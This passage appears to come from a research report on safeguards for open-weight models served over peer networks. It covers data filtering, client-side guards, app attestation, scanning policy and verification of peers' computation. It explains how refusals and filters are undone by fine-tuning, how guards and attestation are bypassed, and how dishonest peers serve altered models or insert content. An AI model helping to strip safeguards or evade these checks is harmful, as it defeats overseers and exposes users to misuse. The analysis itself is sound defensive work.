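Removing whole documents also discards useful text, such as an article about farming that contains a single sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked medical words and phrases in the training text, and the software replaced them with a placeholder, so the model was never trained to predict them.

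Filtering medical text out of the training data became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on medical exam questions. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while the document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as much.

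Developers can filter a subject out of a model's training data and still teach the model to refuse questions about it, but how well this works depends on how they filter. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models the same refusal training and found that the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without noticeably refusing more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

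Casper and colleagues suggested that methods against tampering might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as the forbidden subject. They first filtered out documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step on some of the removed documents that made the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

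ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(permitted text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text).

The gradient ∇L is the direction of change in the weights θ that raises the loss fastest. An ordinary step moves the weights against the gradient, while a suppression step moves them along it. η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c sets the relative strength of the suppression and was 3 or 5 in the main experiments.

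Glarou and Jaggi then retrained the models on medical papers and counted how many training tokens they needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such papers.

| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it, 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo it, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
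| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, suppression made the safeguard about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone did, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most concerning models are far larger than these.

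The absolute numbers are much less encouraging, because 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the 1.03-billion-parameter model in this experiment. Even a user training through a swarm, at 50 requests of 2,048 tokens a day, would need only about three weeks to train on that many.

Document filtering looks far weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, where it held up through 305 million tokens. The studies covered different subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues trained a model nearly seven times as large. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed for the filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer expert questions. A model may learn how medical papers are written long before it learns the facts in them, so the 305 million figure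 is probably the better guide to dangerous knowledge. Still, the difference between the results is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

### Evidence that filtering can fail

OpenAI reported less success with gpt-oss-120b. The company filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had trained on the full biology datasets. After both models were trained further to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective.

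The comparison shows that halving the data achieved little, but it is weaker evidence about removing a subject almost completely. A fact that appears in 100 documents still appears in about 50 after halving, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately removed too much so that they would miss as little as possible. The gpt-oss result is still a warning to anyone choosing a model for a network that a developer's claim to have filtered the data means little without details of what was removed and tests of what the model still knows.

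Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested how capable an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues acted as an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and trained the model to be as capable as possible in both areas. Overall, the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that it stayed below the "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

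Such a test can support a decision not to release a model, and the developer has full control only until release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such results. The conclusion about gpt-oss applies only to a model from August 2025, and open-weight models have become much more capable since. OpenAI's second reason for releasing gpt-oss was that other open models could already do nearly as much in biology. People can use this argument, like the argument that peer networks add little risk, to justify each new step by pointing to the one before.

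### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

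In a peer network, the client decides what goes into the prompt. A user can add a scientific paper, or connect the model to a search tool that finds one, without changing any weights. An honest peer processes the paper like any other text unless it runs a filter.

How much this weakens the safeguard depends on what information the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the answer, the person could have found it without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a project that requires combining many papers and correcting mistakes. Human experts are better than beginners at finding and using technical literature, and models trained on a subject may likewise be better at it than models trained without it. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models. If it is true, filtering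 would still slow down an attacker who has the right documents.

This weakness also makes filtered models more acceptable to legitimate users. A virology lab could use one through a peer network and put its own papers in the prompt, without a company having to approve its access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an operator could similarly give only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive knowledge. A network without an operator has no one to decide whom to trust, so access would depend on who already has the documents.

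### Skills that are hard to separate

Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these facts with general tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. A model can show these tendencies without any special information. In some experiments, filtering out toxic text made models easier to manipulate. Filtering therefore cannot replace refusal training, even though refusals are easier to remove.

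Cybersecurity material is difficult to filter for another reason, which is that the same texts teach both defense and attack. Someone who repairs a flaw in a program needs to understand how an attacker might exploit it. Much of the remaining skill is ordinary programming, which developers have good reason to keep. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive hacking among the cases where it is still unclear whether filtering can help.

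The medical experiments show that filtering can damage related knowledge even when the boundary is clearer. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, token filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 1.01 for biology questions and 0.12 for general questions. Filtering with suppression raised it by 0.59 and 0.16, respectively. Biology was affected more because it overlaps with medicine, and hacking overlaps with programming at least as much. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking might produce a model that few programmers would want to use, and a network would struggle to attract volunteers to serve it.

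### What remains unsolved

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering training data one of the most durable defenses but advises against relying on it alone. Casper and colleagues list several problems that researchers would have to solve before they could make stronger claims for filtering. Filters have to work in many languages and on images as well as text. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they may need stricter filters. It is also unclear when a model can work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts, which removing every dangerous document would not prevent.

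Most studies of tamper resistance test only further training, although people can also tamper with a model by merging it with another, deleting parts of it or compressing it. Researchers have no agreed set of attacks to test against and measure resistance in different units, which makes results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues leave open whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

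Better methods would also help only with future models, because filtering has to happen before pretraining and nobody can add it to weights already in circulation. A peer network could choose to serve only filtered models, and the models on honest peers would then contain little dangerous knowledge for a malicious user to extract. But the network's operators would need a filtered model that could compete with unfiltered ones. According to the forum post on tamper resistance, a single developer who declines to filter can also undermine everyone else's efforts.

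## Safeguards in the user's software

A network that has to serve an unfiltered model can still add a guard, and in Petals the obvious place for it is the client. The client handles the embeddings and the sampling, so it is the only participant that always has both the prompt and the answer as plain text. It can therefore run an ordinary guard without reconstructing text from hidden states.

The client would also be a good place for a probe because it receives every peer's output. With 22 peers, that is 22 hidden states per token, or about 315,000 numbers, from points throughout the model. Anthropic's linear probes worked better with more layers, and a peer has access only to the few layers it holds.

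### Fitting a guard on the user's machine

A guard can strain a small computer. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) points out that a model followed by a separate guard needs two full passes through language models, which is impractical on weak devices. This is less of a problem for a Petals user, because the peers run most of the model. For BLOOM, the client's main job is applying the final table, which takes about 7 billion operations per token. A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, so it would roughly double the client's work. It would also add 8 gigabytes to the 12 gigabytes of memory that the client requires. Speed matters less, since a swarm that generates 0.83 tokens per second leaves the guard more than a second to process each one.

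*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a smaller guard that checks prompts before they reach the model and runs on a computer's main processor and its NPU, a low-power chip for AI tasks. It doesn't depend on a particular model's hidden states, so it would still work when a user switches models. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes another, which checks for both safety problems and personal data in a single pass. In a swarm, a client could use such a tool to remove names and addresses from a prompt before sending it to peers, who could otherwise recover them.

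*Distilling Safe LLM Systems* proposes replacing the guard with a soft prompt that makes the model behave as if it had one. Petals clients can already place soft prompts before the user's text, so a client could include a safety prompt by default and leave nearly all the extra computation to the peers.

### When the user controls the client

Anyone who runs the open-source client can delete its guard. Petals advertises this freedom in its project description: users can choose any sampling method, send data along custom paths through the model and inspect its hidden states. Casper and colleagues still think releasing filters alongside open-weight models is very valuable.

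The person using a computer isn't always the person who controls it. Parents, schools and employers can install a client with a guard and use ordinary account settings to stop others from changing it. A child could still find an unfiltered website, but would have to look for one. If the guard is on by default, adults who never change their settings also keep it.

The guard can also protect users from a dishonest peer. The client picks the words, but the last peer can largely control the choice, because it can download the same final table and calculate a hidden state that gives almost any word the highest score. It could insert an insult, a link to a fake bank or instructions for self-harm, and a guard on the finished text has a fair chance of catching these. But a guard that checks for harmful content won't detect a wrong date or a subtly altered medicine dose. The peer can also download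 an open guard and test its changes against it in advance.

### Businesses that run the client for others

A visitor to a business's website can't remove a safeguard that runs on the business's server. The Petals chat application used such a server, and Borzunov and colleagues also let other developers send requests straight to it. A filter in the web page would have missed those direct requests, but one on the server would have covered them too.

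The business has an operator's powers over its own visitors, including monitoring and banning them. It can also update its guard for everyone at once if someone maintains the software. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* dates the last change to the Petals chat application's code to April 22, 2024, so a business still using the application would have to fix new problems itself.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Large providers already have working technology for 15 of them. But Ansari found them reliable only if the deployer (the party that offers the model to users) cooperates and the users have limited or moderate skills. A business that offers a swarm's model to its customers can be a cooperative deployer. Someone who runs a Petals client at home is both deployer and user, so if that person is malicious, the deployer won't cooperate.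 Ansari's ratings are for commercial providers, and he treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in their coverage.

The business's rules don't apply to someone who installs the client and joins the swarm directly, because the peers treat that person's software like any other client requesting computation.

Peers could give businesses a reason to filter their visitors' requests. Suppose each member of a network may make 50 requests a day, and a business wants to offer the same allowance to each of its 1,000 visitors. It needs a quota of 50,000 requests a day, which peers could grant in return for a deposit and a promise to filter. A business that let its visitors misuse the model would risk losing the deposit and the quota. But peers would need some way to detect the misuse, and an individual could pose as a business to get the larger quota.

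### Proving that an app is genuine

A network could instead require everyone to use an official client with a built-in guard. The simplest way to enforce this is to put a secret code in the client and have peers reject requests without it. This proves only that the sender knows the secret, which anyone can read if the client is open source and a skilled person can usually extract if it is closed. SwiftRocks' *App Attest* describes a similar approach by iPhone developers, whose apps checked the phone for signs of tampering. Hackers easily fooled these checks, because an app's own logic can't be trusted on a device that the attacker holds.

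App attestation moves part of the proof of an app's identity into hardware, and the server checks that proof. With Apple's App Attest, the phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in a protected chip. The server sends a random number that it will accept only once. Apple then signs a statement that ties the public key to that number and to the app's identity. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the statement also lets the server check which version of the app is running and how the user got it, such as from the App Store or as a test build.

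After that, the app can sign each request. It calculates

n = SHA-256(a, SHA-256(request)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and a contains the app's identity and a counter that goes up with every signature. The phone signs n with the private key. If someone alters the request, the hash no longer matches. If someone sends an old request again, the counter is too low.

In a swarm, the request would be the embeddings that the client sends. A peer that received a valid signature would know that a particular version of the official app sent those embeddings from a genuine Apple device. If that version blocks forbidden prompts, the peer can conclude, without reading the prompt, that the guard approved it. Someone who removes the guard has to sign the altered app under a different identity, which the peers would reject. Signing every message would take 4,400 signatures for a 200-token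 answer from 22 peers, so the app would probably sign a temporary key once and use it for the rest of the session.

Unlike filters on the peers, a guard in the user's software doesn't require peers to interpret hidden states. Each request also passes through one guard instead of several, so false alarms don't add up. Signature checking could also be on by default. Like a default against gradient requests, this would work well until the network grew large.

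Google offers a similar service called Play Integrity. The two companies' systems and Android's own hardware attestation accept different devices:

| Method | What it proves to a peer | What it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| App Attest | A known version of the app is running on a genuine Apple device | Modified apps and all other companies' devices |
| Play Integrity | An unmodified app from Google Play is running on a device that Google has certified | Modified apps, copies from elsewhere and uncertified devices |
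| Android hardware attestation | The hardware, operating system and app match keys that the network accepts | Any system or app whose keys the network has not accepted |

### Ways around attestation

An attacker can set up one device only to produce attestations from a genuine app and pass them to modified copies on other devices, according to the accepted answer in an Apple developer forum thread, *How can a compromised device pass attestations*. Apple provides a fraud metric based on how many keys a device has attested. It can expose someone who supplies hundreds of modified clients, but a person acting alone needs only one key to misuse the model.

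These systems also assume that an app has one server. Google encrypts its verdict for the app's developer, so a volunteer's machine couldn't read it without the developer's help. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) gives the default limit as 10,000 requests a day. If each of 22 peers needed a separate verdict, the network would reach that limit after about 450 answers. The developer could apply for a higher limit, or check each client once and issue a pass for the peers, but the network would then depend on the developer's server.

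Most people who run a Petals client use a computer rather than a phone, and neither company's attestation system covers ordinary Windows or Linux machines. App Attest works on Macs, but Apple advises servers to trust a Mac's key only if the computer's full security settings are on. A network that required attestation would lose many of its current users.

MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps and found that about 90% contained neither Play Integrity, Google's attestation service, nor the service it replaced. Even among banking apps, the figure was 89.7%. Many apps have no server to protect, so this doesn't show that attestation fails. Google has suggested that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorized use, though this presumably reflects ordinary abuse more than determined attackers.

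### The cost to privacy and openness

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has added Play Integrity to an AI service. Sneddon (2026) reports in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* that the browser requests a token from Google and passes it to a Mozilla server, which forwards AI requests to other companies' machines. Mozilla uses the tokens to limit how much each person can use features such as Smart Window. People with uncertified phones can still run the browser but may lose some of its AI features. Open-source developers objected because many people choose Firefox on Android to avoid depending on Google.

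Phones that fail Google's test aren't necessarily insecure. Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reports on a dispute over GrapheneOS, a version of Android focused on privacy and security. Its developers accuse the banking app Revolut of locking out some of their users while still supporting Android 9, which came out in 2018. Revolut says the restriction is for security. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends Android's hardware attestation instead of Google's test, because app developers can use it to accept other operating systems. A swarm could do the same, but someone would have to decide which systems to accept.

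Attestation also makes people easier to track. An App Attest server stores a public key for each device, and peers that stored those keys could link all of a user's prompts. The network could avoid this by checking a device once and then giving it anonymous tokens like those used in Privacy Pass, though the token issuer could still refuse anyone it chose.

The main drawback for researchers is that they couldn't change the client. Peers would reject modified software whether a linguist had changed it to try a new sampling method or a criminal had changed it to remove the guard.

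### Scanning on the device

In client-side scanning, software on a person's device checks content before the device encrypts or sends it. Some proposals would only block what the scanner finds, while others would also report it to a company or the police. A scanner that only blocks can keep its result on the device, so it reveals much less than one that also reports.

Apple announced a scanner for images of child abuse in 2021 and quietly dropped the plan in 2022 after criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The system would have compared photos with fingerprints of known images. That method wouldn't work for most AI misuse, because a newly written prompt has no fingerprint on file. A scanner for prompts would need a classifier, which makes more mistakes than fingerprint matching.

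Supporters of scanning argue that nothing else can find abuse images sent through encrypted services. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, replied that scanners can fail, criminals can evade them, and those in power can misuse them. They also rejected the claim that scanning is safer because it happens on the user's own device.

The British government has since proposed a version that only blocks images. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* (June 2026), it called on Apple and Google to block nude images on phones and tablets by default, without collecting any data. Adults could lift the block by proving their age. Child-protection charities welcomed the plan, pointing out that abusers often pressure children into making the images themselves. According to Clubic's *Royaume-Uni : Apple et Google ont 3 mois pour scanner les photos*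 (2026), the messaging service Signal objected the same day, warning of a surveillance infrastructure that might become uncontrollable.

The two sides disagree partly because the government describes what the software would do at first, while Signal warns about what it could do later. An update could make it block new subjects or start reporting people, and most users would have no way to check. The risk depends on who controls the updates and whether outsiders can inspect them.

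In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the British minister told Parliament in September that the two companies' offers were not enough and promised a law. Martin reports that on November 16 the regulator Ofcom said the existing Online Safety Act gives it no power over devices. Another part of the act lets Ofcom order a company to use approved scanning software, but it had not announced any approved tool. Ofcom also dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it was highly confident only in tools that detect abuse images, and judging whether a chemistry question is dangerous is harder than detecting fraud or abuse images.

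The European Union has moved away from scanning encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of a planned law against child sexual abuse. Companies may scan other messages voluntarily under temporary rules that last until April 2028. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's permission, but the Commission and the member states' governments disagree. The next talks are due on December 8.

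None of these plans concerns AI prompts. Even if a law extended them to prompts, a serving peer could not verify that a scanner was running unless the user's device could attest to it. The British plan covers only phones and tablets, so it would leave out the computers on which most people run a Petals client.

### Whether to require approved clients

A guard on the user's device can be more private than an operator's monitoring, because no company has to keep the conversation. Attestation would stop most people from removing that guard, since few would set up a second phone to produce signatures. The case for requiring attestation is strongest if most misuse is casual, but nobody has measured how much of the misuse on a peer network is.

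The argument against requiring attestation across the swarm is that it would mainly burden people who mean no harm. Researchers, Linux users and owners of uncertified phones would lose access, while a determined attacker could use a compromised phone or rent a machine and run the model alone. Whoever approved the official client would also gain the power to change its rules for everyone. These problems are much smaller when a business requires attestation only in its own app, because the people it shuts out can still use the swarm.

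A network could also use attestation the way Mozilla does, to limit use instead of enforcing a guard. If each attested device gets one quota, a person who wants 200 quotas needs about 200 devices. At $100 per used phone, those would cost $20,000, whereas tying up 200 refundable $20 deposits would cost $200 a year. People without a suitable phone could pay a larger deposit instead and remain free to modify their client.

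## Checking that peers ran the right computation

Deposits can also discourage peers from cheating, provided the network can detect it. A peer paid to run a large model can save money by running a small one. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper fraud, in which a peer claims to use a graphics card but runs an ordinary processor and returns dummy values in the correct format. A peer can also compress the weights, add hidden instructions to the prompt, or serve a copy of the model that no longer refuses anything.

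The user sees only the answer. As Anthropic notes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), even a high-quality answer doesn't show which model wrote it. Yimo Lin and Zhen Zhang, in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, contrast this with Bitcoin, where finding a valid hash takes a lot of computation but checking it takes a single step. Checking a model's answer seems to require running the model again.

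### Weight digests

A weight digest is a hash of a model's weight file, and changing a single number in the file changes the digest. If the developer publishes the digest, volunteers can confirm that they downloaded the real model. In layer-split serving, each group of layers needs its own digest because no peer has the whole file.

Checking a peer's reported digest takes almost no work, but a dishonest peer can report the digest of the right file and run a different one. Someone also has to establish which model the digest belongs to. Lim and Yong (2026) warn in *Seal, Then Sample* that a cryptographic commitment identifies particular weights, not "a marketing name". If a gateway lists the digest of an altered model, honest peers will run that model.

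Digests are more useful as part of a contract. In Lin and Zhang's design, the gateway signs a job contract before it sends out a request. The contract contains the weight digest, software versions, sampling settings, price and a digest of the input. The requester and the peer each keep a copy, so a later check can compare the peer's work with the contract.

### Running the job again

An audit checks a peer's work by repeating some or all of the computation. In the simplest version, a second peer runs the same request and the network compares the two answers. This works best if both peers always pick the most likely token instead of sampling at random. Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 16 requests of this kind across two models, and each model gave word-for-word identical answers, though all the answers carried the same hardware label.

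Honest peers with different hardware can disagree because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 as 1. It calculates 10,000 + (−10,000 + 1) as 0, because it rounds −9,999 to −10,000. Different graphics cards add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the hidden states they compute differ slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, which may change the rest of the answer.

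A network could avoid this by making every machine do the arithmetic exactly the same way. Wu and colleagues describe opML, a system that does this and settles disputes by bisection. In a simplified version, the peer and a challenger compare their hidden states halfway through the model. If the states match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this finds the disputed layer among BLOOM's 70 in at most seven comparisons, and a referee has to recompute only that layer. Wu and colleagues object that identical arithmetic slows down every request, including those nobody disputes.

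Repeating a job on a second peer doubles the total computing time if that peer also generates the answer token by token. A checker can work faster because it already has the answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but the graphics card reads the model's weights from its memory once instead of once per token, and those reads take up most of the time when a model generates text.

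### Fingerprints of hidden states

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) uses this faster pass to compare hidden states instead of answers. The peer saves a fingerprint of the hidden states from its last layer, and a checker with the same weights recomputes them. Saving the full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B would take 8,192 bytes per token, while a TOPLOC fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

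To make a fingerprint, the peer finds the 128 largest numbers in a hidden state, ignoring their signs. Large numbers suffer least from rounding differences. The peer then looks for a polynomial

P(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₁₂₇x¹²⁷

that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions. Exactly one such polynomial exists, just as exactly one straight line passes through two points. The peer therefore has to store only the 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and a two-byte number used to encode the positions.

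The checker finds the 128 largest numbers in its own hidden state and compares them with the values of the polynomial at those positions. Computers store these numbers in two parts, an exponent that gives the scale and a mantissa that gives the digits. TOPLOC rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much among the numbers whose exponents match.

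In tests of TOPLOC with different graphics cards and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Running a different model produced at least 125. Secretly adding to the prompt produced at least 67, even when the addition was a short instruction to praise tacos. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but it might not always distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation because the gap between them was small.

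*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check text that untrusted machines generated for training a reasoning model. Checkers could verify the text up to 100 times faster than the machines produced it. They could also check only a random sample, since the machines didn't know which outputs would be in it.

A peer can still cheat by writing the answer with a small model and then running the large model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. They also expect slight changes to the weights to be hard to detect, which matters for safety because a little training is enough to remove a model's refusals. They didn't test a model altered in this way.

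Checking the choice of words could help with both problems. The checker's pass also gives the probability of each token, so the checker could flag answers full of words that the right model would almost never pick. If the right model would open with a refusal 90% of the time on certain prompts, a peer whose answers to those prompts nearly always start by helping would soon stand out.

### Checking each part of a split model

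In layer-split serving, a fingerprint taken after the last layer may show that something went wrong, but not which peer caused it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) solves this by checking each segment of the model separately. Several peers hold each segment, and for every request, a publicly verifiable random draw selects one of them to run the segment and others to check the result.

A scheduler records the hidden states that pass between segments. Each checker takes the recorded input to its segment, runs the segment's layers over all the tokens in one pass, and compares the result with the recorded output. Checkers for different segments can work at the same time.

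Checkers have a reason to be lazy, because most work is honest and they could simply approve everything. VeriLLM therefore makes them commit to the numbers they calculated before a random draw decides which ones they must reveal. If a share α of a checker's numbers is wrong, the chance that n random samples miss every error is at most

(1 − α)ⁿ.

If half the numbers were wrong, ten samples would miss the errors about 0.1% of the time. VeriLLM also sends checks and real requests in the same format, so peers can't behave well only during checks.

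Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, but their detailed measurements suggest a little more. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and checking took 33, or 2.6% as long. Checkers work in parallel, so that figure measures waiting time. Three checkers per segment would use about 8% as much machine time as inference.

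Recording the results on a blockchain costs about $0.004 per request. BeeNet's published price for 128 output tokens is about a thousandth of a cent, so the fee would be roughly 400 times the price of the answer. At these prices, a network could afford to check only a small sample of short requests.

VeriLLM assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, though a particular committee may have a malicious majority. If 30% of checkers are malicious, this happens on 22% of randomly chosen three-member committees, and those committees could reject good work. A peer whose work is rejected can appeal to a larger committee. With 15 members, the chance of a malicious majority falls to 5%. Appeals don't help when a malicious committee approves bad work, because the peer that cheated won't complain. In that case, VeriLLM relies on an honest checker to prove the error. Every peer must also put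 down a deposit, which makes it expensive to gain a majority with sybil identities.

Any check that compares hidden states across different hardware must allow small numerical differences. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious peer can do serious damage while staying within that tolerance.

### Comparing peers with one another

Gaia's peers form groups that are supposed to run the same model with the same knowledge base, a collection of documents the model can consult. Validators ask every peer in a group the same question and look for answers that differ from the rest, so they don't need access to hidden states. To measure the difference, another model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning.

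Yuan and colleagues tested this by asking three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They report that the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the spread within one model. This ratio overstates the separation because the two quantities are measured differently. By their formulas, the distance adds up the differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the spread is an average per number, which makes it about 39 times smaller (the square root of 1,536). Measured the same way, the distance between models was only about 0.8 to 1.7 times the spread of individual answers. Averaging 25 answers reduces the spread by a factor of five, so validators can still tell the models apart, but only with many answers.

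Polling takes little compute, but it checks only the answers to validators' questions. A peer that recognizes these questions can answer them with the right model and serve everyone else with a model that takes less compute. The method also assumes that most peers in a group are honest, since otherwise the honest ones would look like outliers. Questions such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* wouldn't reveal that a model had stopped refusing requests, so a group would also need to ask questions that the right model refuses to answer.

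Other networks judge only how good an answer is. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which evaluators score answers from 0 to 10 and the scores determine payment. Malicious evaluators can distort the result, so the paper tests alternatives to a simple average. If four evaluators give 7, 7, 8 and 8 and a fifth gives 0, the average drops from 7.5 to 6, but the median drops only to 7. A high score is not evidence that an answer is safe, because clear and accurate instructions for something dangerous could score very well.

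### Zero-knowledge proofs

A peer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, like those in the anonymous quotas, to show that a particular set of weights produced an answer from a given prompt, without revealing anything else. The peer does extra work to make the proof, and anyone can check it without having the weights or trusting other peers.

Such proofs are possible because some calculations are much easier to check than to perform. Lim and Yong describe one example, called Freivalds' check. Suppose a peer claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, W and X, gives Y. If each table has n rows and columns, repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

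r · Y = (r · W) · X.

This takes about 3n² steps. For n = 14,336, the length of BLOOM's hidden states, that is nearly 4,800 times less work than recomputing Y. A random r will almost certainly expose a wrong Y. Full proof systems use related tests, but they also make the peer commit to the weights and intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, so the checker doesn't need the tables.

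Proofs need exact arithmetic, which means converting the model to whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. Proving a 4,096-token sequence took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and cost 6.4 cents. The proof took up 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core could check it in 19 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model. The converted model's most likely next token matched the original's in only 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models, once converted, scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and math tests.

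The time needed to prove that a model ran correctly has fallen quickly. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) took just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The earlier system zkLLM took about 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, and Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token.

Solberg's proofs reveal some information about the weights, so they suit only open-weight models. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage.

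Most volunteers couldn't make these proofs. Solberg's system needs up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and FlashProve needs about 260. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured another system at 57 tokens per minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, using 24 processor threads and no graphics card.

Proving randomly chosen parts of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. In Lim and Yong's system, the peer commits to the numbers at every boundary between parts of the model before it learns which parts it must prove. For Llama 2 70B, they divided the computation into 163 parts and proved the first, the last and three random ones. This took 1,259 seconds. A peer that cheated in one of the 161 parts between the first and last would have a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of getting caught, and 37 such audits would raise that to 50%. But even a 1.9% chance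 can deter a peer if the penalty is at least 54 times what it gains by cheating.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight digest | A file contains the agreed weights | Almost none | The peer runs that file |
| Repeating the job | Two peers gave the same answer | Up to the cost of the original job | The peers don't collude, and their arithmetic matches |
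| TOPLOC | The final hidden states fit the agreed model | One fast pass by the checker | The checker is honest and has the weights |
| VeriLLM | Each segment's output fits its input | About 2.6% of inference time per checker, plus blockchain fees | Most checkers are honest |
| Gaia's comparison | The peer's answers resemble the group's | Repeated test questions | Most peers are honest and don't recognize the tests |
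| Zero-knowledge proof | The agreed whole-number model gave this result | About 41 to 95 times the cost of inference | The cryptography and the software are sound |

### How many audits a network needs

A network can audit rarely if cheats have enough to lose. Lin and Zhang show that cheating doesn't pay when

p · d · (B + E) ≥ g.

p is the chance that the network audits a given job, and d is the chance that an audit catches cheating. B is the peer's deposit, E is its unpaid earnings, and g is what it gains by cheating on the job. A peer that gets caught loses B and E, so the left side is its expected loss.

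Instead of asking for a large deposit, the network holds back each payment for W days. A peer that completes λ jobs a day at a payment of r each will then have

E = r · λ · W

waiting for it. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating on a job saves at most the payment for that job, because otherwise honest work would lose money. With g = r and no deposit, the condition becomes

p · λ ≥ 1 / (d · W).

The left side is now the number of audits per day, and the right side no longer depends on the peer's workload. Busier peers have more unpaid earnings at stake, so a smaller share of their jobs needs auditing. With d = 0.9 and W = 7, the minimum is 0.16 audits per peer per day. A safety factor of 2 raises it to 0.32, or roughly one audit every three days. That is one job in 6,300 for a peer that completes 2,000 a day, and one in 32 for a peer that completes ten.

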